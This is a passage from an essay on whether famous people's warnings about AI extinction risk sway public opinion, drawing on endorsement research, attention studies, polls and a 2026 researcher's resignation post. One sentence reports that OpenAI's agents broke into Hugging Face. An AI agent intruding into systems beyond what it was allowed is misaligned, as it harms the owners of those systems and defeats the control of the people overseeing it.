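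The two economists found that, in states that held primaries, Obama's share of the vote was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties where circulation of Winfrey's magazine was 10 per cent higher, after allowing for differences in race, sex, income and other factors. They estimated that her endorsement won him about 1,016,000 votes, with a plausible range of 423,000 to 1.6 million. He beat Hillary Clinton by about 279,000 votes in the states they covered. They also estimated that Winfrey brought out about 2.2 million extra voters, so some of them probably voted for his opponents.

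Counties with many of Winfrey's readers might differ from others in some way the economists had missed, so the economists looked for the same pattern where her endorsement could not have caused it. Her magazine's circulation did not predict support for Obama in the 2004 Illinois primary, before she had endorsed him. The circulation of *Self* and *People*, magazines with similar readers, did not predict more votes for him in the primary states. Donations to his campaign rose after the endorsement in the counties where her magazine sold best, but not after an imaginary endorsement two months earlier.

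The result is convincing, but few celebrities could have as large an effect. Garthwaite and Moore picked Winfrey because they thought her endorsement was the most likely to have a measurable effect. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, its sales rose from about 12,000 copies in three months to about 643,000. She also asked for something easy, a vote on a fixed day for one of two candidates whom most Democrats liked. People who hear Stephen Hawking or Prince Harry warn about superintelligence have no similar vote to cast.

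Their study also gives reason to be cautious about polls. In 2007, 69 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, while 60 per cent thought it would help Obama. People are poor judges of what influences them, so a survey in which they say they don't care what celebrities think about AI would not prove that celebrities have no effect.

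### Attention, belief and action

Most celebrity campaigns produce no vote count, only a burst of attention that is easy to mistake for a change in opinion. On 28 February 2016, Leonardo DiCaprio spoke about climate change in his Oscar acceptance speech to 34.5 million live viewers. *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas, Althouse and colleagues, 2016) used past data to forecast how many tweets and searches there would have been that day without the speech, then compared the forecast with the actual numbers.

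On the day of DiCaprio's speech, tweets about climate change or global warming were 636 per cent above the forecast, about three times the rise on an average day of the UN climate conference a few months earlier. Google searches for "climate change" rose 261 per cent that day and were still 39 per cent up four days later. People also searched for "hottest year", which resembled a phrase in the speech, but not for "electric car", which DiCaprio had not mentioned. So for a few days, the speech led people to look for more about what he had said. Leas and colleagues left open whether he changed anyone's opinions or behaviour.

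Attention to a celebrity's story sometimes leads people to act. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in The New York Times that she had undergone a double mastectomy because she carried a gene that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. The health economists Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena found in insurance records that use of the genetic test rose by about 64 per cent in the next three weeks. But the share of tested women who went on to have a mastectomy fell, which suggests that many of the additional women were at lower risk than those usually tested.

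Readers of Angelina Jolie's essay about her BRCA1 mutation could book a genetic test. People alarmed by Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence could at most sign a petition or write to a politician, which does little unless many others do the same. A celebrity who warns about AI can therefore get plenty of attention, and even change beliefs, without any visible result.

### Has anyone tested a famous name on AI?

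No published experiment seems to have tested the same AI warning under a famous name and an unknown one. Hovland and Weiss made a similar comparison when they attributed the same article to either Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. Researchers have compared responses to news about AI's effect on the environment from a scientist and from a journalist, but neither was a celebrity and the news was not about extinction.

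A 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, came closest to testing whether famous voices change public opinion. According to *Paper Summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she measured how far particular articles and videos raised awareness of the risk among Americans and Dutch people. A CNN clip featuring Hawking looked especially effective. His reputation may have contributed, but the clip also differed from the other items in length, format and wording, so the study can't isolate his influence.

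The follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, has the same weakness. An item from The Economist raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers suggested that trustworthy outlets have more effect. They may be right, but a more persuasive article would have produced the same result. Asking people the same question just before and just after an alarming article also encourages them to give the answer the researchers seem to want.

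In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's student tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message did most to make people think the risk was high. Telling people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear in winning support for it. Most of the famous warnings have tried to frighten people without telling them that regulation would work.

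### What the arguments do without the fame

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

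Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose from a few broad ranges and the median crossed from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer at all. The 15 who had heard little about the subject changed most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

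Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who choose to spend an evening hearing why everyone might die are not typical. Their estimate began at 50 per cent, while the median among AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Nobody checked whether the newcomers still believed it a month later. But Soares is not widely known, and an hour of argument, with objections, still changed the views of people who had not heard it before.

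Reading has some effect too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little or no effect. They also gave a separate "Doomsday" group extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people whose answers they analysed had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing after reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they now thought people would lose control of AI, although much of the articles was about that. A frightening text may worsen people's opinion of AI in general more easily than it convinces them of a particular danger.

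Critics of famous warners have long worried that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

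The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

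So the distraction argument is weak as a claim about ordinary readers. It could still be true of ministers and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view, a claim that showing people headlines in an online survey can't test.

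### Whom people trust on AI

Americans tell pollsters that they want to hear from scientists. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, found that the most trusted sources on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Those who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as academics. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) similarly found that respondents trusted independent scientists and distrusted chief executives.

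These questions compare professions, so they are weak evidence about any one famous person. Many people who trust scientists get their information elsewhere. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the top sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. A famous person may therefore be able to reach these people by passing on what scientists think, as Gordon-Levitt tries to do.

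A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists have the public's interests in mind. A cosmologist would therefore reach one party's voters more easily than the other's, which gives campaigners a reason to want both Steve Bannon and Stuart Russell as signatories.

Musk is a special case because people's feelings about him affect what they think of his products. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* of May 2026, Americans described AI and its makers in their own words. Their opinion of Grok depended less on the chatbot than on whether they already liked or disliked Musk.

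### Public concern and the polls on a pause

Concern about AI has grown, but the famous warnings explain the timing poorly. When Pew first asked in 2021, seven years after Hawking and Musk began their warnings, 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure was 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed at about half since, and was 50 per cent in 2025 (Washington Times, 2026). The pause letter and the extinction statement also came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and may have contributed, but ChatGPT, which anyone could try, was a much bigger change in most people's lives.

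People can worry about AI's effect on jobs without hearing from a celebrity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse, and that seven in ten expected it to cut the number of jobs.

Campaigners paid for some of the polls most favourable to strict rules. YouGov asked about the CAIS extinction statement for the AI Policy Institute, which wants AI regulated, and Bryson Gillette polled for FLI. Polls that campaigners did not commission include one by NBC News, reported in *Poll* (Smith, 2026), and two by YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and, for The Economist, *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026). These polls asked about risks, trust and rules rather than a pause.

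| Date | Poll | For whom | What Americans said |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | FLI | Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | FLI | 64% wanted superhuman AI never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
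| January 2026 | YouGov | YouGov | 56% thought the rules on AI were not strict enough |
| February 2026 | YouGov | The Economist | 58% had little or no trust in AI |
| March 2026 | Smith | NBC News | 57% of voters thought the risks outweigh the benefits, and 34% the opposite |

The independent polls agree with the campaigners' polls, so FLI's result does not simply reflect who paid for it. But the headline figure overstates how firm support for a pause is. In the Bryson Gillette poll, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of all respondents must have backed both that and an immediate halt. These people were probably expressing caution more than choosing a policy. Before answering, respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which most people would not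 have had in mind.

The interviews finished on 5 October 2025, before Prince Harry, Bannon and the others signed FLI's statement on 22 October. The signatories joined an existing majority, though earlier warnings from famous people might have helped to create it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that extinction warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. They thought this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. But a message test measures reactions to wording, so it can't show which message would keep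 people involved for years.

### A post by someone nobody knew

Ten months later, an extinction warning from someone who was not famous did mobilise people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, explaining on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had more than 172 million views when The Week covered the story later that month.

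That is about 28 times the views of Sam Harris's talk on TED's site, and more than 2,000 times the number of signatures on FLI's superintelligence statement. These numbers measure different things, since X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, even if the same person sees it twice, while signing takes a decision. But even if only one view in ten was a person who read the post, Coxon reached more people in weeks than most celebrity warnings ever have.

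The next day Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, told voters about a tweet from "a guy you probably never heard of until today", according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). In July he had proposed a new federal agency for AI, but now he said that this did not go far enough and backed a pause in AI development. One message rarely changes a politician's stated position so quickly, though El-Sayed was also campaigning in a state where many people worry about their jobs.

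Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for slower progress. House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, as The Week reported. Bernie Sanders had urged a pause in August, and he and Congressman Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Coxon seems to have sped up a movement that others had started.

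Unlike a film star, he knew what people inside a leading laboratory thought, and he quit his job there two months before it went public, which made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. He also had good timing. Billy Perrigo, a journalist quoted in The Week, noted that the post came at the end of a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An unknown researcher who wrote the same words in 2016 would probably have reached a few hundred followers.

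He also had help from amplifiers. El-Sayed's video is a small example of better-known people passing on an unknown person's warning. Usually the order is reversed, as in 2014, when the public heard from the famous person first and the specialist later, if at all.

Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, complained that the debate about extinction missed the point, because AI companies need oversight whatever the odds. He is right that the case for oversight does not depend on extinction. But El-Sayed and the House Democrats responded to the talk of extinction by asking for more oversight, so the two subjects did not compete for attention in this case. Nobody seems to have polled the same people before and after the post, so its effect on public belief remains a guess.

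### Did Musk make AI risk partisan?

Musk is the best-known person to have warned about AI, and he has since become a leading Republican donor whose chatbot caused scandals. If his politics had damaged the cause, Democrats should have become less worried about AI, or at least less worried than Republicans.

Concern about AI grew more among Democrats than Republicans in the years when Democrats were turning against Musk. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, about half of each party said so. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers concluded in October 2025, as they had in 2022, that AI was not a polarised issue. FLI's pollsters found that autumn that heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in both parties.

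A partisan gap has opened since then, but it is more about AI companies than about the danger of AI. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score had been 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and was now 12 points higher. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened. In February, YouGov found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, though most people in both parties did not. Republicans had previously been the more wary party. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), an experiment on political uses of AI, found that 39 per cent of Republicans in the control group supported a ban on AI, against 28 per cent of Democrats.

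Axios dates the change to the two years in which the White House changed hands and AI advanced quickly. That timing fits Trump's influence better than Musk's. Trump's administration has promoted the industry and he has called the danger a hoax, which gives loyal Republicans reason to worry less about AI and Democrats reason to distrust it. Musk's warnings would make Republicans worry more.

Some conservatives still cite Musk's warnings about AI. The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, an opinion column on a right-wing site, quotes his remark about "only a 20% chance of annihilation" beside Amodei's 25 per cent, and says that left and right both distrust the institutions developing AI. The column shows no sign that Musk's politics had weakened the argument for its readers, who mostly share them.

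Politicians have divided more sharply than voters. In September 2026 House Democrats wanted laws immediately, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushing would mean losing to China. Kennedy's bill was an exception to this split. If AI risk does become a partisan issue among voters, it will probably be because they followed their leaders.

Musk may still have harmed the cause. The polls mostly cover AI or AI companies and seldom extinction, and nobody can know how worried Democrats would be if he had stayed out of politics. His conduct has done more obvious damage to xAI than to warnings about AI risk. Americans who dislike Musk can reject Grok and still fear superintelligence, perhaps more so because he is trying to build it.

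### Do celebrity lists make the danger look silly?

Endorsements can backfire. Garthwaite and Moore cite a field experiment in which researchers told voters in Pennsylvania that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates for the state legislature. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for them. The best reason to worry about lists of celebrities is that a name that attracts some people can repel others.

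FLI's lists partly guard against the problem, because they include people almost everybody likes and people almost everybody dislikes. A Republican put off by Susan Rice can see that Steve Bannon signed too. But readers may remember the name they hate more than the one they trust, and journalists choose which names go in the headline. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

There is also little evidence that such lists have made the danger look unserious. The public's worry did not fall after October 2025. In the weeks after Coxon's post, the prominent objections were about other things, such as whether Amodei and Altman wanted to protect their businesses and whether China would overtake America. Sceptics attacked the people selling AI much more than the actors. That could mean the actors did no harm, or that nobody powerful had noticed them enough to object.

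Campaigners could cheaply test whether famous voices change public opinion. They could show FLI's statement to three groups of voters, one seeing only the scientists' names, one only the celebrities' names, and one no names. Then they could ask each group how serious the danger is, and ask again a month later.
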